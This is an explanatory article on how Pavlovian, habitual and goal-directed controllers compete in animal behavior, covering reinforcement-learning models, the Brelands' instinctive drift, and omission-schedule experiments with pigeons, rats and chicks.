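# Competition among Pavlovian, habitual and goal-directed controllers in animal behavior

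## Three ways learning can control an action

Animals learn which events go together and which actions bring reward, and these two kinds of learning can favor different actions at the same moment. Researchers who study such conflicts use experiments to distinguish at least three "controllers", or processes that learn from experience and can prompt actions. Pavlovian control attaches largely innate responses, such as approach or withdrawal, to cues that predict reward or harm. Habits are learned actions that continue even when the animal no longer wants their outcome. Goal-directed actions depend on knowing which outcome an action brings and on wanting that outcome now. The subject comes from the psychology of animal learning and takes much of its mathematics from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from reward by trial and error.

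A hungry rat is in a small chamber with a lever, a food tray and a light just above the lever. Over several weeks, the rat has often seen the light come on a few seconds before a pellet dropped into the tray. It has also earned pellets by pressing the lever. Now the light comes on, and the rat walks over and puts its paws on the lever. Animals tend to approach things that predict food, so the rat may be heading for the light and touching the lever only because it is in the same place. Or pressing may have become routine after hundreds of repetitions, so that the sight of the lever is enough to start the movement. Or the rat may want this kind of pellet and know that pressing the lever delivers it. The walk across the floor looks the same in each case, so an observer can tell the causes apart only when something changes, for instance when touching the lever makes the rat lose food, or when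 the rat no longer wants the pellets.

### Two contingencies

A contingency is a rule that links one event to another. Under a Pavlovian (or classical) contingency, a cue comes before an outcome that arrives whatever the animal does. Pavlov's dogs heard a bell and then got meat powder whether or not they salivated, and they came to salivate at the bell alone. Under an instrumental (or operant) contingency, the outcome depends on the animal's action, as when an animal gets a food pellet only if it presses a lever.

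In Pavlovian learning, an animal learns from experience what a cue predicts, but its response to the cue is mostly a product of evolution. *Safety out of control*, a 2016 review of dopamine and defence, describes both specific and general responses. A cue can trigger preparation for the particular outcome it predicts, such as salivation before food. It also triggers more general behavior: approach and engagement when the cue predicts reward, and inhibition, disengagement and withdrawal when it predicts punishment.

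In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) set out the law of effect, the founding principle of instrumental learning. When an animal makes several responses in the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur, while those closely followed by discomfort become less likely to recur. To avoid guessing at the animal's feelings, Thorndike defined satisfaction as a state of affairs that "the animal does nothing to avoid" and often works to reach or keep. Psychologists now call this strengthening "reinforcement" and the event that produces it a "reinforcer."

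In Thorndike's account, the bond links the situation to the response. The pellet strengthens the bond but isn't part of it, so a rat that learned only in this way would press the lever without any knowledge of pellets. Edward Tolman, the chief opponent of this view, argued that animals learn a "cognitive map" that includes which action leads to which outcome. Drummond and Niv, in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, point out that a rat that has stopped wanting its reward should press less on Tolman's account but as much as before on Thorndike's, at least until it has had some new and worse experience with the lever. Rats do either, depending on their training.

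An experimenter can set a purely Pavlovian or purely instrumental rule, but the animal may learn from any regularity the rule creates. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, note that virtually all conditioning involves both Pavlovian and instrumental contingencies. A rat that earns a pellet by pressing a lever also sees the lever just before every pellet, so the lever becomes a cue for food. In Pavlovian training, a dog that salivates at the bell then receives meat, and a follower of Thorndike could argue that the meat rewarded the salivation. We therefore cannot tell which controller produced the behavior from the name of the training procedure.

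### Learning from surprise

Most mathematical accounts of Pavlovian learning start from the idea that animals learn when events differ from what they expected. Let *v* stand for the reward the rat expects when the light comes on, and *r* for the reward it then gets. The difference *r* − *v* is the prediction error, and each trial moves the expectation part of the way toward what happened:

v ← v + η(r − v)

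The arrow means "becomes". The learning rate η (eta), a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the step. If a pellet counts as 1, η is 0.2, and the rat expects nothing at first, the first pellet raises *v* from 0 to 0.2. The second raises it to 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.36, and the third to 0.488. The steps get smaller because each pellet is less surprising than the last. If no pellet follows the fourth light, *v* falls to about 0.39.

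Daw and Tobler (2014), in *Value Learning through Reinforcement*, show that this rule computes a weighted average. It can be rewritten as (1 − η)*v* + η*r*, which here means 80 percent old estimate and 20 percent new evidence. Older rewards count for less, with weights of 0.2 for the latest, 0.16 for the one before it and 0.128 for the one before that. A high learning rate makes the rat quick to notice change but also easily swayed by a run of luck. If food follows the light on a random half of trials, *v* keeps fluctuating around 0.5.

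Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner extended the idea to several cues in 1972. In their rule, the animal adds up the predictions of all the cues present and computes a single error from the total. This explains a finding called blocking. Suppose a tone already predicts a pellet perfectly, with a value of 1, and the experimenter adds a light with a value of 0. The total prediction is 1 and the pellet is worth 1, so the error is zero. The light gains no value, although food follows it every time. Dogs and other animals behave roughly as the rule predicts, responding little to the added cue when it later appears alone. Daw and Tobler caution that blocking may also have other explanations.

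The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats a whole trial as one lump, and this leads it into a mistake. Suppose the light has a value of 0.8, and the experimenter begins to sound a click just before it, without giving any food on those trials. The total prediction is 0.8, the reward is 0, and the error is −0.8, so the click should become a sign that food will not come. Yet animals can learn to respond to such a click as if it promised food, an effect called second-order conditioning. The temporal-difference rule repairs the fault by computing an error at each moment instead of once per trial:

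δ = r + γv(next) − v(now)

Here δ (delta) is the error, which replaces *r* − *v* in the update, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. When the light follows the click, no food has arrived, but the light already has a value of 0.8. With γ at 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0 = 0.72, and a learning rate of 0.2 raises the value of the click from 0 to 0.144. Because no food now follows the light, the light loses value on the same trial, so the click cannot keep its value indefinitely without further pellets.

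*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) explains that temporal-difference learning uses the prediction at the next step in place of all the reward still to come, so an animal can learn about the beginning of a long sequence before reaching the end. Thorndike had already recognized the problem of delay. He reckoned that a cat would soon learn to turn a button that opened its box after one second, but would almost certainly never learn if the door took five hundred seconds to open. Temporal-difference learning can bridge such a gap when other events fill it, because value passes backward from each event to the one before.

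### From values to choices

The value *v* belongs to a situation. To choose between actions, the rat needs a value for each action. Modelers write this as Q(s, a), the reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. In a task with a single step, the same update applies, Q ← Q + η(r − Q), but only to the action the rat just took. In longer tasks, the target is r plus the discounted value of whatever comes next.

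Suppose pressing always earns a pellet, grooming never does, and the rat has so far done each about half the time. Q for pressing rises toward 1, and Q for grooming stays at 0. The value *v* of being in the chamber stays near 0.5, the average reward there. This is a fair forecast of food, but it doesn't show which action produces the food. Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, build their theory on this difference between Pavlovian values such as *v*, which depend on stimuli alone, and instrumental values such as Q, which depend on stimuli and actions.

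The softmax rule turns Q values into probabilities of acting. With two actions it reads:

P(press) = e^(μQ(press)) / (e^(μQ(press)) + e^(μQ(groom)))

The number μ (mu) sets how strongly the rat favors the better action. At μ = 0, it chooses either action with equal probability. With Q values of 1 for pressing and 0 for grooming, the rat presses with probability 0.73 when μ is 1 and 0.993 when μ is 5. Early in training, when two pellets have raised Q for pressing only to 0.36, a μ of 5 gives a probability of 0.86. The rat therefore still tries the inferior action occasionally, which is how it could discover that grooming had become rewarding. Softmax is a widely used convention, and Dayan and colleagues mention that other rules would also work.

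Only the difference between the Q values affects the result, so a modeler can subtract *v* from both without changing any choice. The advantage of an action, Q − *v*, is how much better it is than the average for that situation. In the example, pressing has an advantage of 0.5 and grooming has an advantage of −0.5.

### Stored values and searched values

A Q value that builds up in this way is a model-free, or cached, value. It is a stored number for how good an action has proved, with no record of which outcome the action leads to. The animal computes a model-based value at the moment of choice, using an internal model of what leads to what. It follows the branches from its present situation to the possible outcomes and adds up what those outcomes are worth to it now, a procedure computer scientists call tree search.

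The two procedures agree as long as nothing changes. If the chamber also has a chain that delivers sugar water, worth 0.6 to the rat, and a pellet is worth 1, both favor the lever. If the rat then eats pellets elsewhere until it refuses any more, a pellet is worth 0. Tree search follows the lever to a pellet worth 0 and the chain to sugar water worth 0.6, so the rat pulls the chain at once. The cached values are still 1 and 0.6, so they favor the lever. With a learning rate of 0.2, the rat would have to press the lever and collect an unwanted pellet three times before the cached value of pressing fell from 1 to 0.8, 0.64 and then 0.512, below the chain's 0.6.

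When the rat stops wanting pellets, it cannot simply correct the cached value. Drummond and Niv explain that this value is a running total of expected reward, and the rat has not stored how much of that total came from pellets. They compare this to a person who has moved house and can easily plan the new route home, yet may turn toward the old address while talking to a friend.

Goal-directed search is flexible but computationally demanding. With two possible actions at each step, a search ten steps deep has 1,024 paths to examine, and small errors in the model accumulate along each one. A habitual controller only has to look up a cached value, but that value takes many trials to become accurate. Drummond and Niv conclude that neither procedure is irrational, and that an animal may combine them, as chess players do when they calculate a few moves ahead and then judge the resulting position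 by experience.

Psychologists define "habit" and "goal-directed" by how an animal behaves in a test, while computer scientists define "model-free" and "model-based" by how an algorithm computes. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues proposed in 2005 that habits are model-free and goal-directed actions are model-based. Much later work builds on that proposal, but it remains a hypothesis. For example, a rat with only a Thorndikean bond between lever and pressing, and no stored value, would pass every behavioral test for a habit.

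According to *Safety out of control*, the predictions behind Pavlovian responses can be model-free or model-based. That distinction therefore doesn't identify Pavlovian control either. A response is Pavlovian if the prediction triggers it regardless of what the response achieves.

### Telling the controllers apart

The test for Pavlovian control uses an omission schedule, in which the experimenter still follows the light with a pellet unless the rat touches the lever beneath it. An instrumental learner should soon stop touching the lever. Its Q values would approach 0 for touching and 1 for holding back, and with μ at 5 it would touch on fewer than one trial in a hundred. If the rat keeps touching the lever much more often than that, reward for touching cannot be the explanation, because touching has never produced food under this rule. Pigeons on this kind of schedule keep pecking a lit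 key, even though they lose food by doing so. *Reframing dopamine*, a 2023 modeling paper, describes the reverse case with punishment, in which an animal must act quickly to avoid a shock but the cue that predicts the shock makes it freeze.

Outcome devaluation distinguishes habits from goal-directed actions. The experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for pellets, then makes the pellets unwanted by feeding the rat its fill or pairing them with illness, and returns it to the lever with the pellet dispenser switched off. The dispenser is off because, if pressing still produced pellets, the rat could learn from each disappointing result, and even a cached value would eventually fall. Dolan and Dayan give two criteria for a goal-directed action: it must reflect knowledge of what the action brings, and the outcome must be desirable at the moment of choice. A rat whose pressing is goal-directed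 therefore presses less from the start of the test, while continued pressing despite devaluation indicates a habit, which experimenters have found mainly after long training.

Devaluation can distinguish goal-directed actions from habits only if the actions are already known to be instrumental. A rat's Pavlovian approach to a light may also weaken after the food is devalued, because the prediction that drives the approach can be model-based. Dolan and Dayan note that running through a maze toward food may also be Pavlovian approach, which is partly why researchers turned from mazes to tasks such as lever pressing.

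A simpler view, the two-route picture, holds that action comes from either an automatic or emotional route or a reasoned one. For example, Rolls (2012), in *Willed action, free will, and the stochastic neurodynamics of decision-making*, describes one path from the evaluation of a stimulus directly to behavior and another through language and multi-step planning. The three-way division refines this picture by separating innate responses triggered by a predictive cue from learned actions that past reward has made routine, although both look automatic.

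## 1961: trained animals whose feeding instincts disrupted rewarded tasks

Keller and Marian Breland came across the conflict between innate and rewarded behavior while running a business. Both had been graduate students of the behaviorist B. F. Skinner, and in 1947 they founded Animal Behavior Enterprises. According to CattleDog Publishing, a publisher on animal training, they wanted to demonstrate a scientific way of training that relied less on punishment. They used operant conditioning with food as the reward. By 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species for zoos, department store displays, trade fairs and television commercials.

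The Brelands set out to learn whether Skinner's principles would work outside the laboratory, and in 1951 they reported that the principles worked across a wide range of species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961), whose title plays on Skinner's *The Behavior of Organisms*, described a series of failures that their behaviorist education had not led them to expect. Several of their animals got worse at tasks that earned them food, such as putting a coin in a box, although by the law of effect they should have improved.

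### Five failures

For one exhibit, a chicken only had to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds to earn food. More than half of the chickens began to scratch at the platform, and they scratched more persistently as the wait grew longer. About another quarter did other things, such as pecking at spots. The Brelands changed their plans and presented the scratching as a dance. In the finished show, the chicken pulled a rubber loop that started a four-note tune, stepped onto a disc and scratched about twice a second for 15 seconds, until the feeder operated. The scratching was unnecessary, because the chicken only had to keep the disc pressed down. One bird might make over 10,000 scratches in a three-hour working day.

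A raccoon had to pick up coins and drop them into a metal box. It quickly learned to pick up a single coin, but when the Brelands introduced the box, it had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it. When they began to require two coins for each reward, the raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse even though it was never rewarded, and the Brelands abandoned their plan for a display with a piggy bank.

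Other chickens worked a vending display. Each bird pulled a loop to release a plastic capsule with a toy inside, and the capsule rolled down a slide. The bird then knocked it out to the customer with one or two pecks and earned food. Most chickens learned this quickly. About 20 percent began to grab the capsules, drag them into the cage and pound them on the floor, and some did this with over half of the capsules. The same birds had earlier pecked stationary capsules off the slide without difficulty, and the trouble almost always began after the capsules started to roll.

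In a miniature baseball game, a chicken pulled a loop to swing a bat and got food if the ball reached the back fence. A cage kept the bird off the field. When the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, well-trained chickens jumped onto the field and chased the ball, pecking it in every direction. They had never had access to the ball before, and chasing it never brought food. The Brelands had to put the cage back.

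The pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. At first a pig would run eagerly from coin to bank and back. Over weeks or months, one pig after another slowed down because it kept dropping the coin, pushing it along the ground with its snout, tossing it in the air and dropping it again. Eventually a pig needed about 10 minutes to move four coins 6 feet, and no longer earned enough food in a day.

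### Instinctive drift

The Brelands recognized each intruding act as part of how that species gets food. Pigs root in the ground, chickens pound seed pods and insects, and a raccoon's rubbing may take the shell off a crayfish. The animals worked harder than they had to, contrary to the "law of least effort" that many psychologists accepted, and most delayed their own food by doing so. The intruding acts also increased with practice, although training should have eliminated them. The Brelands at first suspected the pig was dawdling because it wasn't hungry enough, but when they made it hungrier, the rooting grew stronger.

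Neither kind of instrumental control readily explains this. A hungry pig that knew the coins would bring food should have hurried, and a pig acting from habit should have kept carrying them the way it had before. The Brelands used the term "instinctive drift" for the way a learned behavior shifts, with continued performance, toward a strong instinctive behavior similar to it, even if this delays or prevents the reward. They did not explain why practice has this effect. Dayan and colleagues later suggested that drift grows as habits take over.

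The Brelands concluded that behaviorists had relied on three false assumptions: that an animal comes to the laboratory as a blank slate, that species differences are insignificant, and that all responses are about equally easy to condition to any stimulus. They continued to use conditioning, but argued that nobody could predict or control a species' behavior without knowing its instincts, evolutionary history and way of life.

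The Brelands' evidence shows that such failures happen, but not how often. They chose their examples "more or less at random" from a large number of failures, and did not report how many of the 6,000 animals had performed as trained. They gave few counts and had no control groups, such as pigs that handled coins without getting food for it. They therefore linked rooting to food mainly because it resembled natural feeding. The capsules come closest to a controlled comparison. The same birds behaved differently once the capsules rolled, but by then they had also had more training. A pig that rooted still got food, so a behaviorist could suggest that the delayed reward had strengthened the rooting. That explanation does not work for the baseball chickens, which chased the ball the first time they could reach it.

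### Replies from behaviorists

In a 2001 interview with CattleDog Publishing, Marian Breland recalled that biologists, anthropologists and many psychologists welcomed the paper. Many behavior analysts, as Skinner's followers called themselves, thought the couple were abandoning operant conditioning. Skinner thought so too at first, she said, but they later made up.

Skinner had met the problem himself in the 1930s, when he trained a rat named Pliny to drop a marble into a hole. *Integrating niche-related and general process approaches in the study of learning* (Timberlake, 2001) describes how the rat kept mouthing the marble and snatching it back as it disappeared, so Skinner built a chimney around the hole. William Timberlake, a psychologist at Indiana University, called such adjustments "tuning". In his experience, training a new act or a new species usually produces misbehavior, and experimenters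 usually redesign the apparatus until it stops. When Timberlake tried to build a lever from scratch, the rats chewed it, tugged at it and nosed under it. If he is right, the standard lever works well partly because earlier experimenters removed most of the opportunities for conflict.

The Brelands set the dancing chicken apart from their other cases because behaviorists had an explanation for it. In 1948 Skinner had reported that hungry pigeons given food every 15 seconds, whatever they did, developed individual routines such as turning or swinging the head. He called this "superstition". If a bird happens to be turning when food comes, it turns more, which makes it more likely to be turning when the next food comes. The chicken's scratching could have developed the same way, since it filled the wait without prolonging it and food always followed.

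Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated Skinner's procedure and recorded what the birds did in each second between feedings. Four pigeons got free food, every 12 seconds on one schedule and every 8 seconds on average on another. Just after food, the birds did various things, such as turning in circles or flapping their wings. As the next food approached, nearly all of them pecked at the wall around the food hopper. If accidental reward had shaped this behavior, each bird should have developed a different routine. Pigeons eat by pecking, so Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that expecting food had triggered the pecking.

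They also argued that behavior arises for many reasons, including past experience, instinct and cues for food, and that reward only eliminates whatever is less closely tied to food, much as natural selection removes poorly adapted animals. Without a rule linking behavior to food, reward has nothing to select. They compared Skinner's explanation to breeding white mice for 20 generations without selecting for color, then crediting "accidental selection" for the white offspring. They argued that the law of effect cannot explain why the Brelands' animals did things that delayed food. They found "stimulus substitution", the idea that a cue for food comes to evoke the same responses as food itself, a better explanation, but not a fully satisfying one.

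*The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (Timberlake and Lucas, 1985) reports problems with both explanations. In the first experiment, four pigeons got food every 15 seconds, 40 times a day for 20 days. All four soon behaved almost identically, which counts against accidental reward. Stimulus substitution predicts that they would peck the hopper wall, but they never did. They stepped from side to side along it, bobbed their heads and bumped it with their breasts. Timberlake later reported that chickens on a similar schedule scratch and peck at the floor, so the dancing chicken probably belongs with the Brelands' other animals.

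### Rats and ball bearings

Instinct only partly explains the intruding acts. Raccoons are not born treating coins as food, so the animals must have learned something about the objects they handled, as Burgos (2015) points out in *Misbehavior in a Neural Network Model*. The coin may have become a Pavlovian cue, as a lever does for a rat that presses it for pellets.

In 1978 Robert Boakes and colleagues trained rats to drop steel or nylon ball bearings into a hole for food or water. By Burgos's account, the rats delayed the reward by chewing the balls and doing other things, as the Brelands' animals had. Boakes and colleagues proposed that the sight and feel of the ball had come to predict the reward, and that the resulting responses interfered with delivering the ball. Rats working for water delivered the balls somewhat faster than rats working for food, which fits the idea that the kind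 of reward shapes the interfering response. But the difference was smaller than the theory of stimulus substitution predicts, and the theory also could not explain why the rats took longer with nylon balls.

Timberlake, Glenda Wahl and Deborah King tested the Pavlovian explanation more directly in 1982. In one experiment they paired a ball bearing with food and required nothing of the rats. The rats still directed feeding behavior at the ball, gnawing it, pawing it and carrying it about, much as they did in other experiments where they had to touch it to get food. In those experiments, the behavior delayed their food. Pairing alone was enough to produce it, just as a pigeon will peck a lit key because the light comes before food.

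Accidental reward might still have kept the chewing going. Midgley, Lea and Kirby (1989) addressed this in *Algorithmic Shaping and Misbehavior in the Acquisition of Token Deposit by Rats*. An experimenter recorded each act that might lead toward dropping a ball bearing down a hole, and a computer program gave or withheld food by a fixed rule. The program trained 8 of 10 rats in one experiment and all 5 in another, and took no more sessions than ordinary training. The rats chewed and handled the balls excessively even though the program gave less reward for these acts.

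Burgos showed with simulated neural networks that a single learning rule can produce both the trained act and the intruding one. The interference was greatest in the network where the Pavlovian output inhibited the trained output. Burgos assumed this inhibition when building the network, so the simulation shows that the mechanism could work, but not that animals use it.

### Feeding as an organized system

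Arnet's *William Timberlake* describes a 1975 experiment that gave evidence against stimulus substitution, the idea that a signal for food simply takes the place of the food. Timberlake and Douglas Grant used a live rat on a platform as the signal. If the idea were right, the hungry rats should have bitten the other rat, and the experimenters stood by to intervene. Instead, they explored and sniffed it, as rats do when they find food in the company of other rats.

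In Timberlake's alternative, the behavior-systems account, an animal's feeding behavior is an organized system that includes a general search for distant food, a closer search for food nearby, and the handling and eating of food once found. Learning that an object predicts food activates the whole system, and the object's properties determine which part appears. A rolling capsule or ball prompts chasing, while a coin already in a raccoon's paws prompts handling. Of the three controllers, the Pavlovian one produces these responses.

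Such an account could explain almost any behavior after the fact, so testing it requires predictions made in advance. Timberlake and Washburne (1989, *Feeding ecology and laboratory predatory behavior toward live and artificial moving prey*) ranked seven rodent species by how much fast-moving prey they eat in the wild. They dropped a cricket into the home cage of each of six animals per species. They showed four other animals per species ten rolling ball bearings a day, first without food, then with a pellet after each bearing, and finally with a pellet only if the animal touched the bearing. The table gives the results as percentages, with the most carnivorous species at the top.

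| Species | Killed the cricket | Touched bearing, no food | Touched bearing, food always followed | Touched bearing, touch required | At food tray, food always followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasshopper mouse | 100 | 20 | 7.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| California mouse | 100 | 15 | 10 | 52.5 | 65 |
| Deer mouse | 83 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| White-footed mouse | 83 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 42.5 | 65 |
| Mongolian gerbil | 33 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 52.5 |
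| Egyptian spiny mouse | 33 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 70 |
| Cotton rat | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The species that hunt learned to touch the bearing for food, while the three more herbivorous species hardly did. The observer who scored the trials did not know what each species ate in the wild. The difference between species is direct evidence against the assumption that all responses are about equally easy to condition, although two gerbils reached 30 to 40 percent when the experimenters trained them in smaller steps. The animals also touched the bearing in the same way they touched prey. California mice, for example, "boxed" both cricket and bearing with their front paws.

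Contrary to expectation, touching did not consistently increase when food followed every bearing, although it had in rats. All the species except the cotton rat learned that the bearing predicted food, but they responded to it by going to the food tray. Timberlake and Washburne suspected that the bearings came too close together, or were too big and heavy, to resemble prey.

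## 1965 to 2006: pigeons that peck although pecking cancels their food

The Brelands' pigs still got food after rooting, though late, so the food could have rewarded the rooting. An omission schedule rules out that explanation by withholding food whenever the animal performs the act. F. D. Sheffield used such a schedule with dogs in 1965, giving food after a signal only if the dog had not salivated.

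When the dog did not salivate and received food, the food strengthened the signal as a cue for salivation but also rewarded not salivating, so Pavlovian and instrumental learning should have had opposite effects. Lewon and Domjan (2026) report in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* that the schedule did not prevent salivation. One dog, Vicki, kept salivating through 800 trials.

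Skinner could have accepted this result, because he thought Pavlovian conditioning mainly concerned glands and internal muscles. He and his followers studied operant conditioning using two movements, a rat's lever press and a pigeon's peck at a lit disc called a key. The omission schedule seriously challenged their view only when experimenters applied it to pecking.

### Pecking without a trainer

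Experimenters used to teach pigeons to peck a key by "shaping", giving them grain first for approaching the key and later only for pecking it. In 1968 Brown and Jenkins instead lit the key for several seconds and then gave the bird grain from a feeder below the key, whatever the bird had done. Of 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the key at least once within 160 trials, and most first did so between trials 20 and 40. Pecking did not reliably appear when the grain came before the light or when the two were unrelated. Brown and Jenkins called the effect autoshaping.

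Once a bird has pecked, the grain that follows may reward the peck by accident. Brown and Jenkins therefore concentrated on the first peck, which accidental reward of earlier pecks could not explain. But accidental reward could also have strengthened the approach that brings a bird within reach of the key. Wessells (1974), in *The effects of reinforcement upon the prepecking behaviors of pigeons*, videotaped three pigeons during autoshaping and scored the tapes at a tenth of normal speed. The birds looked at the key and moved toward it more and more before they began to peck regularly, often in the last two seconds before food.

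### Four experiments with costly pecks

Williams and Williams applied the omission schedule to autoshaping in 1969. In their first experiment, a key lit up for six seconds and grain followed, but a peck turned the light off at once and canceled that trial's grain. Ten pigeons were under this rule from the first pairing of light and food, so grain never followed a peck at the lit key. All ten began to peck, and nine persisted. Three other birds were first trained under a rule that allowed food to follow their pecks. After the rule changed, they pecked slightly less but continued for more than 1,000 trials. The birds differed a good deal, and Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, note that only one bird, P19, collected more than 90 percent of the available food.

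This continued pecking is called negative automaintenance. The second experiment showed that the light had to predict food for the pecking to continue, so the pigeons were not pecking simply because they like to peck at lights.

In the third experiment, two keys lit up and went dark together. Pecking one canceled the food, but pecking the other had no effect. The pigeons still pecked, but mostly at the harmless key, so they kept most of their food. Williams and Williams then swapped the keys' roles several times without any signal, and each time the birds soon moved their pecks to the newly harmless key.

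The fourth experiment added a third key that stayed lit all the time and changed position after every trial. Pecks at it had no effect either. Most birds pecked it when it was the only lit key, but when the food-canceling key also lit up, they pecked that one instead. The harmless key that lit up only before food did draw pecks away from the food-canceling key. A key's attraction therefore depended on how well its light signaled when food was coming, which a constant light did poorly.

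### How the pecking sustains itself

On an omission schedule, food follows the light, just as in autoshaping, unless the pigeon pecks. A bird that pecks on 40 percent of trials still gets food after the light on the other 60 percent, so the light remains a fairly good predictor of food. This prediction prompts pecking, and each peck produces a trial on which the light comes on without food. As such trials accumulate, the prediction weakens and the bird pecks less. It then gets more food, which restores the prediction, and pecking returns.

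Neither goal-directed nor habitual control would sustain the pecking. A goal-directed bird that wanted grain and knew that pecking cancelled it would not peck. A pecking habit would require pecking to have been rewarded in the past, but the ten untrained birds had only ever received food after not pecking.

One possible reward for pecking remained. When a bird did not peck, the light went out just as the grain arrived, so the light going out might itself have become rewarding. A peck also turned off the light, so each peck might have produced this small reward. Pecking would then rise and fall as it would on the Pavlovian account, because each trial without a peck would renew the reward value of the light going out. The rises and falls that Williams and Williams observed therefore fit both explanations.

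In *The role of positive conditioned reinforcement in the maintenance of keypecking*, Schwartz (1972) removed this reward. For four untrained pigeons, the key stayed lit during the four seconds of grain and went dark when the meal ended. For two of the birds, a peck still turned the light off, and they pecked on 50 and 47 percent of trials. For the other two, the light stayed on for the full six seconds after a peck, so the only effect of pecking was to cancel the grain. They pecked on 66 and 65 percent of trials. Since all four birds pecked without the hidden reward, it was not necessary for pecking.

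### Chicks that chased their food away

Approach can be as hard to suppress as pecking. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, reports an experiment with 40 newly hatched chicks in a straight alley with a food cup. Photocells tracked the chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction. For half the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick did. If such a chick stood 7.6 centimeters from the cup and stepped one centimeter toward it, the cup moved two centimeters away and the gap grew to 8.6 centimeters. To eat, the chick had to walk 7.6 centimeters away from the cup, which would catch up with it. For the control chicks, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so they could reach it by walking toward it for longer than usual.

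Each chick had 100 trials over ten days and a minute per trial to reach the food. In some groups only the cup moved, while in others the walls around the chick moved with the cup.

| What moved | Cup moved twice as far: trials on which chicks reached food | Cup moved half as far: trials on which chicks reached food |
|---|---|---|
| Cup only | 35% | 99% |
| Cup and walls | 22% | 94% |

Some of the chicks that failed ran after the cup so fast that they slipped and fell. When Hershberger switched the motor off on the last day, every group reached the food on at least 96 percent of trials.

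The chicks for which only the cup moved did well at first, because they walked to a piece of shiny tape on the wall that marked the meeting point. With practice they got worse, as the Brelands' animals had, because they began to turn toward the cup too early and chased it away. One chick in the moving-wall group, No. 3, avoided this by sidestepping along the alley with its head up, watching the tape above the cup instead of the cup, and lowering its head to eat when the tape was directly in front of it. It succeeded on all but 6 of its last 60 trials. When it lowered its head too early, it chased the cup like the others.

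Lesaint and colleagues cite the experiment as a conflict between Pavlovian and instrumental control. Hershberger instead proposed that a chick approaches food by continually trying to close the gap it sees. Because the cup moved twice as far as the chick in the same direction, each step toward it widened the gap. The two explanations are compatible, since the Pavlovian one concerns what starts an approach and Hershberger's concerns how the chick steers. Both fit chick No. 3, which succeeded by not looking at the food. The experiment is a less strict test of Pavlovian control than an omission schedule, because chicks that chased the cup sometimes snatched a beakful as it moved away.

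### Pigeons do notice what pecking costs

The birds that moved their pecks to a harmless key had evidently learned something about the consequences of pecking. Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *The Role of the Response-Reinforcer Contingency in Negative Automaintenance*, measured how much those consequences affected pecking. Eight pigeons saw a red key on some trials and a white key on others. Pecking the red key canceled the food, while pecking the white key had no effect. The experimenters gave food after the white key as often as the bird had obtained it after the red key, so the two colors predicted food equally well. If the birds had learned only by Pavlovian conditioning, they should have pecked both keys equally.

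All eight pigeons pecked the white key substantially more than the other one. They also preferred it when both keys lit up together. When the colors swapped roles, their pecking shifted too. Canceling food after a peck reduced pecking but did not eliminate it.

This result could mean that every peck is partly under Pavlovian and partly under instrumental control, or that pigeons make two kinds of peck. Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds of Key Peck in the Pigeon*, timed how long the beak touched the key and argued for two kinds. On omission schedules, almost all pecks lasted less than 20 milliseconds. When pigeons earned food by pecking, their pecks generally lasted two to five times as long. A bird's first pecks were short on every schedule. Whether pecks were rewarded affected the number of long pecks but not the number of short ones. Schwartz and Williams proposed that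 short pecks come from the pigeon's normal way of feeding and increase whenever food is present, while long pecks depend on their consequences.

If they are right, the key's electrical switch had been counting two kinds of peck, each under a different controller, as one response. But this division does not fit easily with their results from the red and white keys. If nearly all omission pecks are short, and consequences do not affect short pecks, the birds should not have pecked the red key less than the white one. The extra pecks at the white key may have been long ones that food had accidentally rewarded, which would remove the contradiction. Confirming this would require counting short and long pecks separately on each key.

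### The dispute over the size of the effect

Other laboratories sometimes found less pecking when pecks canceled food. Woodard and colleagues (1974), in *Autoshaping*, compared how much pigeons pecked when pecks earned food, when pecks canceled it, and when no food came at all (extinction). The pigeons pecked most when pecks earned food, but they also pecked when pecks canceled it. Powell and Kelly (1976), in *Responding under positive and negative response contingencies in pigeons and crows*, first let birds of both species learn to peck a key that signaled grain. When pecks then canceled the grain, the birds quickly stopped pecking.

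The most direct challenge came from Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen (2006), in *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective*. They put 12 pigeons on an omission schedule for 17 to 27 sessions. One group had already had 14 to 16 sessions of autoshaping, another had had 168 to 237, and a third had spent 4 to 10 sessions earning food by pecking. Pecking nearly disappeared in all three groups, falling to an average of 1.3 pecks a minute. They fitted a curve to the decline and estimated that pecking would level off close to the "operant level", the rate at which pigeons peck a key without any training, suggesting that the light had almost stopped evoking pecks that cancelled food.

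The experiments are hard to compare because they used different measures. Williams and Williams could record only one peck per trial, because the first peck ended the trial. In the 2006 procedure the key stayed lit after a peck, so a bird could peck several times. The 2006 rate was 1.3 pecks a minute. If that rate refers to time with the key lit, and trials lasted six seconds as they did in 1969, the birds made 1.3 pecks per ten trials and pecked on at most 13 percent of trials.

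| Experiment | Pigeons | Earlier training with the key | Light after a peck | Pecking on the omission schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Williams, first experiment | 13 | 3 of the 13 | Went out | Fewer than 47% of trials for 10 birds |
| Schwartz | 2 | None | Went out | 50% and 47% of trials |
| Schwartz | 2 | None | Stayed on | 66% and 65% of trials |
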